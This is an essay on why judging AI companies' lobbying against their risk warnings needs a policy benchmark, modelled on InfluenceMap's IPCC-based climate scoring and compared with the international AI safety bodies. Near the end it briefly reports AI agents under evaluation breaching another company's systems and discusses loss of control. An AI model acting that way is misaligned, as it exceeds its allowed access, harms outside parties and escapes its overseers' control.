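# The missing policy benchmark for judging AI companies' lobbying

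## What a charge of inconsistent lobbying has to show

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, try to shape the laws that govern those models. Several of these companies or their leaders have also warned publicly that advanced AI could cause enormous harm. Critics who compare these warnings with the companies' lobbying sometimes conclude that a company says one thing and lobbies for another, a charge called here the say-do accusation.

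To show that a company's lobbying is inconsistent with its stated beliefs, a critic has to quote those beliefs and also establish which policies a company holding them ought to support. That requires a policy benchmark, an outside standard for which policies count as adequate, against which anyone can compare a company's lobbying. (AI researchers more often use "benchmark" to mean a test of what a model can do, which is unrelated.) Groups that score corporate lobbying on climate change built their benchmarks from the Paris Agreement and the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, but AI safety has no standard that is as widely accepted.

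### The accusation as an argument

Spelled out, the accusation runs like this:

1. The company holds stated risk belief R.
2. The company worked against policy P.
3. Anyone who believes R should support P.

Therefore the company's lobbying contradicts its stated belief.

A stated risk belief is what a company or its leaders say about how likely and how severe harm from advanced AI is. The charge concerns what the company has told the public, so a critic doesn't have to show what it privately believes. The argument is valid, so a reader who accepts all three premises has to accept the conclusion. But critics who already favour P tend to leave the link between R and P unstated, because it seems too obvious to mention.

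Critics can mostly look up what a company has said about risk, with some care about who spoke and when. A chief executive's aside in an interview may not be the company's position, and views stated in 2023 may have changed by 2026. Wording also matters, because "could be catastrophic" commits a speaker to much less than a stated probability does. California's recent law on frontier models, SB 53 (text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025)), requires the largest developers to publish summaries of their own catastrophic-risk assessments with each new frontier model. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company could pay a penalty for falsifying one of these summaries, so they give critics a firmer record to quote.

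### Who did the lobbying, and against which text

Policy engagement means everything a company does to influence public policy, including lobbying, consultation replies, public statements, involvement in trade associations and political spending. Any of these can count as working against P, though some are much stronger evidence than others.

In direct lobbying, a company's own staff or hired lobbyists put its position to officials in its name. A signed letter asking a governor to veto a bill is clear evidence of that position. Companies also belong to trade associations, which lobby on behalf of their members. This lobbying is weaker evidence of any one company's position, because one member may have pushed for the association's position while another went along with it and a third objected in private. In November 2025, for example, Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov.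 Hochul on AI Measure* (2025) described a campaign against New York's frontier AI bill by industry organisations such as NetChoice and the American Innovators Network. Attributing that campaign to any one developer would require at least a membership list, and preferably some evidence of whether the developer dissented.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, distinguishes companies' own positions from those of their industry groups in its late-2025 record. It lists three large developers as having no public stance on SB 53. For a fourth, it reports only that TechNet, an industry group that represents the company, opposed the bill. The institute is right not to word this as "the company opposed SB 53", which would be a stronger finding.

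P also has to be a particular text on a particular date, because bills can change a great deal. A California State Assembly committee analysis of SB 53 recorded TechNet's position as "oppose unless amended", which falls short of opposing any such law. The analysts cautioned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions after amendments that had gone into print late the week before. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, legislators added compulsory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final text. A company that opposed the July version may have had no objection to the law the governor signed.

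These are ordinary problems of evidence, and a patient researcher with access to letters, disclosures and bill histories can usually work through them.

### What the records leave open

Archival records can't establish that anyone who believes R should support P, because R is a claim about danger. Whether to support P also depends on how much P would reduce that danger and on P's downsides.

A little notation makes the gap easier to see. Suppose a company thinks a catastrophe has probability *p* without the policy and *q* with it, that the catastrophe would do harm *L*, and that the policy itself would cost *c*, measured in the same units. On a simple expected-cost reckoning, the company should support the policy when

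(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *c*

R gives values for *p* and *L* but not for *q* or *c*. Suppose two people both put *p* at 10 percent. One thinks compulsory safety plans would lower the risk to 8 percent. The other expects companies to write the plans and otherwise carry on as before, which leaves *q* at 10 percent. The second person is as worried about AI as the first, but has no reason to support a law requiring the plans if it costs anything.

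People do reason this way, including people with no AI company to protect. When Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill, he objected in his veto message, quoted by CSIS, that rules aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller models might be just as dangerous or more so. Even if this is a poor argument, it is an argument against the bill based on concern about the danger.

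A critic can reply that if *L* is as large as some developers say, even a tiny reduction in probability outweighs high compliance costs, and that a company that talks about human extinction while complaining about those costs invites suspicion. This seems a fair answer to objections about *c*, but it doesn't answer a company that says the policy would not reduce the danger, or would increase it by giving the lead to less careful rivals. To answer those objections, the critic needs an estimate of *q* and a reason for it that doesn't depend on already supporting the bill.

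A policy benchmark would provide that ground. Suppose a body that both sides trusted had concluded that P, or something at least as strong, was necessary to keep the danger within an agreed limit. A company that professed R but fought P would then have to explain why that body was wrong. Without such a body, the company and its critic disagree about the policy, and the critic cannot settle the disagreement by citing the company's statements about risk.

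Several groups have a practical stake in a benchmark. Without one, a journalist who reports that a company contradicted itself may only be giving a personal opinion of the bill. Investors cannot compare companies if the standard changes with each new controversy. Legislators hear developers warn about the technology and then testify against the bill in front of them, and they must decide how heavily to discount that testimony. Companies could check their trade associations' positions against a standard known in advance. They could also use it to defend themselves when a critic treats every objection to every bill as hypocrisy.

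### The measures in dispute

The Future of Life Institute groups companies' positions mainly under five headings: the EU AI Act, California's SB 1047 and SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and federal preemption of state laws. Illinois has since added another state measure, SB 315.

SB 1047 was the most demanding of the state bills. According to CSIS, it would have required developers to write and follow a safety protocol, assess and reduce the risks of their models, and be able to shut a model down completely. It also placed duties on outside auditors and operators of large computing clusters.

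SB 53 came a year later, and Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 1047 a stricter version of it. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework describing the dangers they test for and how they will respond to any they find. Developers must also issue a transparency report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The statute defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a large developer as one with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

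New York's legislature rewrote the RAISE Act, originally a different kind of bill, to match California's law. The amended text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeats the Californian definitions almost word for word and has the same framework and transparency duties. But it sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and requires large developers to file an ownership statement with the state's financial regulator. Illinois's SB 315 follows the same template and adds a yearly compliance audit by an independent third party, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, identify as the first such requirement in any state.

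CSIS describes two tiers of duties for general-purpose models under the EU AI Act. Every provider must keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. Providers of the most powerful models, meaning those trained with at least 10^25 operations or singled out by the European AI Office, must also evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. A voluntary Code of Practice spells out how companies that sign it will meet these duties.

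The dates and deadlines differ enough that they need to be compared side by side. Two alerts from the American law firm DWT, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) and *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), give those for New York and Illinois.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Usual deadline for incident reports | Compulsory outside audit or evaluation | Source |
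|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Dead since the veto of September 2024 | 72 hours | Yes | CSIS, Future of Life Institute |
| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 1, 2026 | 15 days | No | AGORA, Goodwin |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Law since December 2025, with amendments of March 2026; takes effect January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | No | DWT |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Law since July 2026; takes effect January 1, 2027, with framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 | 72 hours according to DWT, 15 days according to CSIS | Yes, every year | DWT, CSIS |
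| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Act in law since 2024; Code voluntary | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | Under the Code, with exceptions | CSIS |

R and P have to concern the same harm, so the accusation depends as much on what each measure covers as on what it requires. The three state laws define catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause property losses above $1 billion. It must also involve one of the following: expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight; or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. The European Code also covers harms such as large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. A company that has warned only about manipulation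 of the public has given no reason to expect it to support SB 53, whereas a warning about losing control of its own models at least concerns a harm the law addresses.

Federal preemption means a national law or order that blocks or overrides state laws on the same subject. It is the hardest of the six to use in a charge of inconsistent lobbying because its content varies from one proposal to the next. In 2025 Congress debated a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws and dropped it. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and threatened some states' federal funding. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress preempt state laws with a light national framework. Levy (2026) reported that June, in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, that states had kept legislating.

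Two House proposals paired national uniformity with duties for developers. A bipartisan draft, described in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, would have stopped states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, while requiring large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which followed in July, would set uniform national standards for transparency, incident reporting, risk assessment and independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its audit provisions go further than the law now in force in California.

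Congress has not settled whether federal law should preempt state AI laws. *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (Illinois Attorney General, 2026) reports that in September a bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general asked Congress to regulate AI developers while preserving the states' ability to oversee them. *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reported in late November that EPIC had contested every federal preemption move since the previous December. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and Smith, in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), expects the patchwork of state laws to persist, though a federal standard could follow.

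"The company lobbied for preemption" could therefore mean that it supported a bare ban on state laws, which would leave developers with fewer duties, or a national statute with compulsory audits, which could leave them with more. A critic who wants to show that a company worked against P has to find out which one it supported.

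## How climate scoring turns the Paris goal into a policy benchmark

A critic of an oil company faces the same gap between a stated belief and a particular policy. The company can accept that the planet is warming and still call a carbon tax useless or badly drafted. InfluenceMap, a non-profit think tank that has scored corporate climate lobbying since 2015, closes much of this gap with an outside standard. It compares companies' positions with the IPCC's account of what would have to change for the world to stay within a warming limit that governments have adopted. In August 2025 InfluenceMap said its database, LobbyMap, covered roughly 1,000 companies and 300 industry associations.

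### From a temperature limit to findings about fuels

In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments agreed to hold global warming well below 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. How much warming is too much is partly a question of values, so no one can settle it with a climate model. Because governments have agreed on a limit, people who score climate lobbying don't have to choose one themselves. Governments have not agreed on a limit for the risk from AI. Each country in the Paris Agreement also publishes a plan for cutting its own emissions, called a nationally determined contribution, which matters when a company lobbies on a specific law.

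The temperature limit alone isn't enough to decide whether to support a new gas terminal, so InfluenceMap turns to the IPCC, which the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up in 1988 to inform governments about climate change. The IPCC has 195 member governments and does no research of its own. Its authors assess the published literature. Outside experts and governments comment on the drafts, and governments comment again on the final draft before a plenary session approves it. The authors also state their confidence in each finding, based on the quality and consistency of the evidence and how far it agrees. Where they can, they give a probability.

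Much of the IPCC's guidance on cutting emissions comes from scenarios, which are descriptions of possible climate futures. Researchers produce the numbers in these scenarios with integrated assessment models, which combine assumptions about how societies will develop with estimates of the effect on the natural world. The IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C covered 90 pathways consistent with that limit and 132 consistent with 2°C. Its 2022 report on mitigation analysed more than 1,500 scenarios and sorted them by the warming each would probably produce. They ranged from scenarios that exceed 4°C to scenarios that hold warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot, meaning that temperatures stay within the limit or pass it only slightly before coming back down.

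A single scenario is a poor guide to action. InfluenceMap's *Methodology for Assessing Corporate Climate Policy Engagement* (2020 version) cautions that a model's results depend heavily on its assumptions, such as how population growth affects demand for food. The IPCC therefore looks for results that hold across many models and pathways, and reports those as findings.

The pathways differ much more on gas than on coal. In the 2018 report, among pathways with little or no overshoot, the middle half had coal supplying 0 to 2 percent of the world's electricity in 2050 and gas supplying 3 to 11 percent. Across all 1.5°C pathways, the change in total gas use between 2020 and 2050 ranged from a fall of 88 percent to a rise of 85 percent. The scenarios behind the 2022 report show a similar pattern. *Why all fossil fuels must decline rapidly to stay below 1.5C*, an analysis of those scenarios published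 by Carbon Brief, reports that supply falls on average by 95 percent for coal, 62 percent for oil and 42 percent for gas. It finds relative consensus on the pace for coal and oil, but wide variation in the long-term role of gas.

InfluenceMap set stricter rules for a fuel when the pathways allowed less use of it. Under its 2020 coal benchmark, a company that supported new coal plants scored negatively even if it promised to capture their carbon dioxide. Under the gas benchmark, a company could support some continued use of gas and still score well if it attached strict conditions on carbon capture and methane leaks.

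The IPCC's work gives a critic independent grounds for estimating *q* in the previous section's inequality, which is the danger that remains if governments act. It also takes some account of cost, because most of the models calculate the cheapest way to reach a target. But the findings describe whole energy systems, so they can't show by themselves that a particular bill would work.

### Scoring statements about fossil gas

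According to InfluenceMap's summary of the IPCC's 2022 report, the role of gas in 1.5°C pathways shrinks by 20 to 60 percent by 2050, and gas use peaks in 2035. Carbon capture is key to any continuing role for gas in electricity generation. Keeping existing fossil fuel infrastructure in use would by itself produce more emissions than the 1.5°C limit allows, so some plants have to close early or run less, and developers have to cancel new ones. The IPCC also calls switching from one fossil fuel to another, such as from coal to gas, a "limited and dangerous strategy".

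The group used these findings to describe the kind of statement that earns each score, and it publishes a real example of each. "Unabated" gas is gas burned without capturing the carbon dioxide.

| Score | What earns it | Published example |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | Support for stringent intervention to remove unabated gas, on a timeline that fits IPCC guidance | Australia's Clean Energy Council argued for renewables with storage and only a small role for gas |
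| +1 | General support for reducing gas, or acceptance that any remaining gas must depend on carbon capture | An Indian steelmaker backed decarbonisation and warned that gas would still add significantly to its emissions |
| 0 | Support for reducing gas, without enough detail to compare with the guidance | The head of an Australian energy users' association called for policy that keeps the lights on, lowers prices and decarbonises the system |
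| −1 | Support for a continued role for unabated gas, or praise of gas as "clean" or "low-carbon" | A corporate web page credited natural gas with helping to reduce carbon emissions |
| −2 | Opposition to the move away from gas, or support for new investment and supply | The head of the American Petroleum Institute urged leaders to encourage oil and gas development |

The score for the last example, a social media post from February 2024, can be traced back to the Paris goal. An analyst scored the post −2 because new oil and gas development risks locking in fossil fuels. That rule rests on the IPCC's finding that emissions from existing infrastructure would already exceed the carbon budget for 1.5°C, the temperature goal that governments adopted. Someone who thinks the score is unfair can identify the step they dispute, whether that is the analyst's reading of the post, the IPCC's assessment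 of the evidence, or the choice of 1.5°C as the goal.

A company's profile can contain several hundred scores like these, which the group combines into one figure from 0 to 100. In 2020 InfluenceMap described this figure as a weighted average "normalized" to that scale, without giving a formula. A simplified version ignores the weights and converts the average score *s* directly:

figure = 50 + 25 × *s*

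The average score is then converted to a scale of 0 to 100, where −2 becomes 0 and +2 becomes 100. Suppose a company has made five statements about gas, scoring +1, +1, 0, −1 and −2. These add up to −1, so the average is −0.2, which converts to 45.

InfluenceMap (2024) treats a score of 75 or more as broad alignment with science-based policy, 50 to 74 as partial alignment, and anything below 50 as misalignment. Under the simplified formula, a company needs an average of at least +1 to count as broadly aligned, and it is misaligned if its negative scores outweigh its positive ones. ExxonMobil scored 49 percent in InfluenceMap's *US Corporate Climate Advocacy Going Into 2025* (2024), which described the company's advocacy as misaligned. If the real conversion is close to the simplified one, ExxonMobil's positive and negative scores almost cancelled out, and "misaligned" implies more consistent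 opposition than the score indicates. A reader who wants to know what the company did has to look at the individual statements.

The standard distinguishes between companies. Of the 178 American companies and associations that the group had fully assessed by December 2024, 25 were aligned, 83 partly aligned and 70 misaligned.

### When a government's proposal takes precedence

The gas benchmark works for judging general arguments about energy, but it is less useful when a company objects to a specific clause of a bill. For those cases, InfluenceMap uses a government policy benchmark, which it takes from the proposal of a government body responsible for carrying out a country's Paris commitments. It calls a standard drawn from IPCC findings a science-based policy benchmark.

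The science-based benchmark is the default. Analysts use it when a company talks about the future role of a fuel, answers a consultation in which the government has not yet proposed anything, or asks for a policy that its country lacks, such as a carbon price. The government benchmark takes precedence if the company is lobbying on a specific policy and four conditions hold:

1. A government body with responsibility for the country's Paris commitments has clearly communicated a proposal or position on that policy.
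2. The proposal is still close to its original intent, and industry has not already reshaped it significantly.
3. The government remains a party to the Paris Agreement.
4. The proposal is not clearly at odds with IPCC guidance.

Analysts then score the company on how far it supports the proposal. A company gets +2 if it strongly supports the proposal or asks for something stronger, and −2 if it opposes the proposal outright. A company that says it supports the proposal but asks for major changes that would weaken it gets −1. In 2017, for example, Ford said it supported annual increases in American fuel economy standards but argued for a less stringent programme, and InfluenceMap scored this −1.

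The group calls this approach "policy neutrality" because it doesn't judge how good a government's policy is. After checking for a clear conflict with the IPCC, it assumes that the body responsible for meeting the Paris commitments is the best available authority on what the country should do. It doesn't estimate how much a given bill would reduce warming. RWE, a German power company, scored −2 for calling its government's plan to end coal power by 2038 "clearly too early". A stricter critic might have called 2038 too late, because coal falls from about 32 percent of the world's electricity in 2020 to roughly 7 percent in 2030 in the 1.5°C pathways of the 2018 IPCC report. But a global average doesn't fix a date for Germany. Choosing one requires weighing the country's own circumstances, and a government that has accepted the Paris goal has a better claim to do that than a scoring group.

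The condition about industry influence prevents a company from earning credit for supporting a law it helped to weaken. In February 2024 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) dropped existing gas plants from its draft limits on power plant emissions. According to InfluenceMap, the Edison Electric Institute, the main trade group for American utilities, said it appreciated that the agency had acknowledged its concerns. If a utility had pressed for that change and then endorsed the final rule, an analyst who compared its position only with the final text would record support and miss its opposition to the draft.

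This condition is hard to apply precisely. Companies comment on almost every important regulation, and officials usually change something in response. The method has no threshold for how much change is too much. InfluenceMap still tracks companies' positions on the final 2024 power plant standards, which left out existing gas plants.

### What the American withdrawals have meant

The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice, which has tested the condition that a government must remain a party. During President Trump's first term, InfluenceMap stopped accepting new benchmarks from the federal government. It used positions the EPA had taken while it still accepted the Paris goal, or those of the nearest state authority. For car emissions, it used the standards the EPA had set in 2012 and confirmed in 2016, which California's air regulator judged in 2018 to need no change. A company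 that lobbied to weaken those standards scored as an opponent of climate policy, even though the EPA at the time agreed with the company.

President Trump announced the second withdrawal on January 20, 2025, in an executive order that the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the Paris Agreement* analyses. According to Amnesty International's *How is US President Trump impacting global climate action?*, the withdrawal took effect on January 27, 2026. In June 2025, the EPA proposed to repeal the power plant standards it had finalised under President Biden.

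The United States was still formally in the Paris Agreement at that point, so the membership rule did not yet exclude the repeal as a benchmark. Even so, InfluenceMap did not give companies credit for agreeing with the EPA. Its *US Policy Update* (2025) discussed an industry coalition that had endorsed the agency's new view that fossil fuel power plants do not contribute significantly to emissions. InfluenceMap judged such statements to be misaligned with the IPCC and with the EPA's finding that the power sector had produced about a quarter of the country's emissions. A proposal to lift all greenhouse gas limits on fossil fuel power plants clearly conflicts with IPCC guidance, which is enough to disqualify it as a benchmark under the published conditions.

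Since January 2026 no federal proposal has been able to meet those conditions. Climate Action Tracker, which assesses governments' climate policies, records that in February 2026 the EPA rescinded its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, and that in September it repealed the standards strengthened in 2024. Under the method's general rules, lobbying on federal measures like these should now be judged against the science-based benchmarks, while state bodies such as California's regulator may still supply government benchmarks. This is an inference, because the group wrote the rules before the second exit and their American example is the EPA as it stood in November 2019.

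If the standard had come only from the government in office, a utility could have scored well in 2024 for supporting limits on power plant emissions and again in 2025 for supporting their repeal. Tying the government benchmark to the Paris goal prevented that. It also means that a government's opinion counts only while that government accepts the goal, so the scores can't help anyone decide whether leaving the agreement was wise.

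### How the IPCC came to supply most of the standard

In 2020, InfluenceMap still used government benchmarks for nearly all of its questions about climate policy, and used the IPCC mainly to judge whether a company described climate science accurately. InfluenceMap acknowledged that governments' plans fell short of the Paris goal, so a company could support everything its government proposed and still not be lobbying for 1.5°C. Much corporate advocacy also concerned no specific proposal, such as an oil company's advertising about the long-term future of gas.

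The IPCC's 2018 report covered the energy mix, carbon prices, electric vehicles and carbon capture in some detail, so the group used it to set five benchmarks, for coal, gas, oil, nuclear power and renewables. The group planned to apply them cautiously, to broad arguments about energy and to governments that had rejected the Paris Agreement, to avoid prematurely judging national policies that were still developing.

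The IPCC added more detail in its 2019 report on land use and its 2022 report on mitigation, which has six chapters on particular sectors and the policies needed to change them. By September 2024 InfluenceMap was scoring most of its evidence against science-based benchmarks, a shift it attributes to this more detailed guidance and to growing public concern about greenwashing. The IPCC was already 30 years old when it published the report behind the first five benchmarks, and InfluenceMap scored mostly without them for the first few years.

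Newer findings have also changed how a given statement is scored. In 2020 a company that favoured replacing coal with gas could score 0 if it left unclear whether it saw gas as a long-term solution. Under the current benchmark, InfluenceMap gives −1 for supporting the switch without clear conditions on carbon capture, and −2 for preferring it to zero-carbon options. If the statement that scored −1 in the worked example was of this kind, it could have scored 0 under the older rule, which would raise the company's figure from 45 to 50 and move it from misaligned to partly aligned. A company can therefore drop a category even if its statements stay the same. This is reasonable if the evidence has changed, but anyone comparing scores from different years needs to know which version of the benchmark produced them.

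### Where judgement enters

The IPCC describes its assessments as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". Its findings are conditional, such as that the use of unabated gas has to fall if the world is to stay within 1.5°C. InfluenceMap says it follows a similar philosophy and does not prescribe exactly which policies companies should support. But it ranks companies' positions when it gives one +2 and another −2, and the IPCC publishes no such ranking. The ranking follows from the IPCC's findings only if one also adopts the Paris goal. A high score therefore means that a company's lobbying fits that goal as InfluenceMap interprets it, which does not settle whether the company favours good policy overall.

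Interpreting the goal also involves a choice. The Paris text mentions both "well below 2°C" and 1.5°C, and pathways that satisfy only the looser wording leave more room for fossil fuels. The group prefers findings that involve the most mitigation, which in practice means 1.5°C with little or no overshoot. Findings that meet the Paris limits with less ambition or urgency come second. A company could sincerely support a pathway that keeps warming to 1.8°C, describe it as consistent with Paris, and lose points. The group can answer that governments promised to pursue 1.5°C and that its benchmark holds companies to that promise. That reading is defensible, though the text allows others.

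The science leaves most room for dispute on fossil gas. OIES's *Energy Transition Scenarios* (2024), from the gas programme of an energy research institute in Oxford, notes that about 85 scenarios limit warming to 1.5°C and that they differ very widely on gas demand in 2050. It criticises people who rely on a single scenario from the International Energy Agency, in which gas use falls to very low levels. InfluenceMap avoids this mistake by using findings from many scenarios, but a gas company can still cite the few 1.5°C pathways in which the world burns more gas in 2050 than in 2020.

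The spread in gas demand across scenarios is a weak defence of unabated gas. Researchers writing in Carbon Brief found that the scenarios with more gas rely on levels of carbon capture and removal that may be unachievable. A company that cites those scenarios should therefore support strict requirements for carbon capture, and the benchmark gives credit for accepting that condition. The spread is a better reason not to treat any one figure for gas demand in 2050 as settled.

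Somebody also has to decide which description each statement fits. InfluenceMap says it designed the system to give identical results whoever does the scoring, but matching real statements to the scale takes judgment. Kolli, Vaghefi and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Evidence Extraction and Scoring for Corporate Climate Policy Engagement*, tried to automate the scoring using data they had prepared with InfluenceMap. They gave a small language model the passages that human analysts had selected and asked it for a score. It matched the analysts' score exactly about 35 percent of the time, and about 67 percent of the time it either matched exactly or came within one point on the same side of zero.

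Larger models would probably do better, and the experiment didn't measure how often two trained analysts agree, which would be more useful to know. The results do suggest that it is easier to establish whether a company supports or opposes a policy than how strongly. A one-point disagreement on a five-point scale can still move a company across a threshold, as in the coal-to-gas example.

### Why the standard commands wide acceptance

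The scores involve a lot of judgement, but they are harder to dismiss as a campaign group's opinion because different groups set the goal, wrote the findings and grade the companies. Governments chose the goal and reviewed the IPCC reports before approving them. The scientists who wrote the findings have no part in grading companies. A company that rejects the gas benchmark has to explain what is wrong with a published finding, or with the way InfluenceMap applied it. InfluenceMap makes this easier by printing the finding, the scoring rule and the company's own words on the same page. It also invites comments on each benchmark, and says it has more than 500 direct exchanges a year with over 200 large companies and industry associations about its assessments.

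Climate Action 100+, an investor initiative, also uses the standard. Its company assessments include scores based on both types of benchmark, according to InfluenceMap. This shows that large investors find the standard credible enough to use, but not that every gas producer accepts it. The current US government does not accept the Paris goal, on which the standard depends.

A charge of inconsistent lobbying applies only to companies that endorse the goal, so it doesn't depend on universal agreement. A coal producer that openly rejected the Paris Agreement would score badly, but it wouldn't be contradicting itself. ExxonMobil, by contrast, called on Donald Trump after the 2024 election to keep the United States in the agreement. In the same communication, according to InfluenceMap, it criticised the climate measures passed under President Biden. The company may have good objections to those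 measures, but because it endorsed the Paris goal, critics can fairly ask how it would meet that goal without them.

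## What scientific reports and expert surveys on AI can supply

To copy InfluenceMap's method, someone scoring AI lobbying would need a limit that governments have adopted, a way to measure how close the world is to it, scenarios that connect action to outcomes, and a body that assesses the research. AI has two such bodies and plenty of measurements of what models can do, but no agreed limit and very little research showing what any particular policy would achieve.

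| Part of the standard | Climate | AI in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed limit | Well below 2°C, with efforts towards 1.5°C | None |
| Measured quantity | Temperature and emissions | Test scores for capability, but no accepted measure of danger |
| Scenarios | More than 1,000 in the IPCC's 2022 report, sorted by warming | A few, describing how capable AI might become |
| Assessment body | IPCC, whose reports governments approve | Two expert bodies, whose reports governments do not approve |

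### Who writes the assessments

At a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, governments agreed to support a scientific report on advanced AI, which is chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner. Seventy-five experts contributed to the interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024). They offered no confident view on many questions because scientists had not yet reached a consensus on the risks. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), had 96 expert contributors, and the second, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), had more than 100.

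Governments have little control over the text. For the 2026 edition, advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations gave technical comments on a draft. Outside researchers, civil society groups and companies also commented, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The writers then decided what to change. Both editions say they aim to inform policy and do not recommend specific measures. In an interview for Transformer, *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Bengio said that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year" and left the response to policymakers.

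The United Nations created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives it 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. The Secretary-General recommends them and the General Assembly appoints them, with no more than two from any one country or institution. They must disclose conflicts of interest. Each year they produce one report, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and they can add briefs on particular topics. Military AI is outside their remit. The first members' term began on February 12, 2026, according to Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington.

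Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, compares the UN's AI panel with the IPCC in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Developing countries wanted governments to help guide the panel, but richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. The panel reports every year, while an IPCC cycle takes six or seven years. The annual schedule suits a fast-moving technology but leaves less time for review, and the topical briefs get less scrutiny than the annual report. Oweke also doubts that the panel can stay independent of industry, because four of its members work mainly for large American technology companies.

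The panel's independence from governments makes its findings more credible as science but less useful as a policy benchmark. A government that has approved a finding in a plenary will find it awkward to disown later, and a company that rejects it has to argue with governments as well as scientists. Governments have not approved the AI reports' findings in this way, so neither constraint applies. The United States nominated a Commerce Department official as an adviser to the 2025 safety report, but it does not appear among the nominating countries listed in the 2026 edition. It also objected to the UN panel, which has two American members. The Inquirer quoted an American representative, Lovelace, who said that the United States would not "cede authority over AI" to international bodies open to authoritarian influence and complained about how the UN had chosen the members. UN Secretary-General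 António Guterres said that three UN bodies had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates.

The two bodies also overlap. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, and two senior advisers to the 2026 safety report, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are members of the UN panel. The panel also cites the safety report repeatedly. A scorer should therefore not count agreement between them as two independent confirmations.

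### What the assessments say about policy

In its *Preliminary Report*, published in July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that companies largely design the methods for testing their own models' safety, and that government experts mostly receive the data developers choose to share. This finding comes close to something a scorer could use. The panel concluded that without rigorous independent assessment, of the kind the drug and aircraft industries already have, assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill.

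If a developer lobbied against the yearly outside audit in a bill like Illinois's SB 315, a scorer could cite the panel and mark the company down. The low mark would be easy to defend if the company had told legislators that outside scrutiny adds nothing, but harder to defend if it had said that audits should be voluntary for now. The panel favours a mix of binding law and softer instruments such as voluntary commitments, so the company could cite the same report. The IPCC's findings on gas are tied to the 1.5°C limit, but there is no agreed limit to which the panel's finding on audits could be tied.

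The panel also counted more than 40 types of governance instrument and found that few come with any measure of their real-world effect. Some have no measurement tools, and others have tools that measure only inputs such as effort or spending. The panel says it cannot yet draw confident conclusions about how effective these instruments are. In the notation used earlier, the missing number is *q*, the danger that remains once a policy is in force. The panel plans a brief on governance instruments and how to evaluate them, which could do more for a future benchmark than another survey of the risks.

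Both bodies acknowledge disagreement, though mostly in general terms. The contributors to the first safety report wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major" about capabilities, risks and ways of reducing them. The UN panel describes its text as a broad consensus and does not expect any member to endorse every point. Neither statement shows how many contributors doubt a particular finding. The panel is more specific about conflicting evidence. For example, it reports both a relative fall of roughly 15 percent in employment among young American workers in occupations exposed to AI and Danish data that show almost no effect.

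The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's first brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (September 2026), examined an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had occurred together in a real system. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat uncertainty about one as evidence that people will be able to keep such systems under control.

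Seven months earlier, Bengio and colleagues had written that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose loss-of-control risks. Models improved in the meantime, but the two bodies also defined "loss of control" differently. The safety report used the term for systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The panel's brief uses it for any situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, which is a much easier condition to meet. A company that warned of "loss of control" in 2025 might have meant either, so a critic who compares the warning with the company's lobbying has to find out which.

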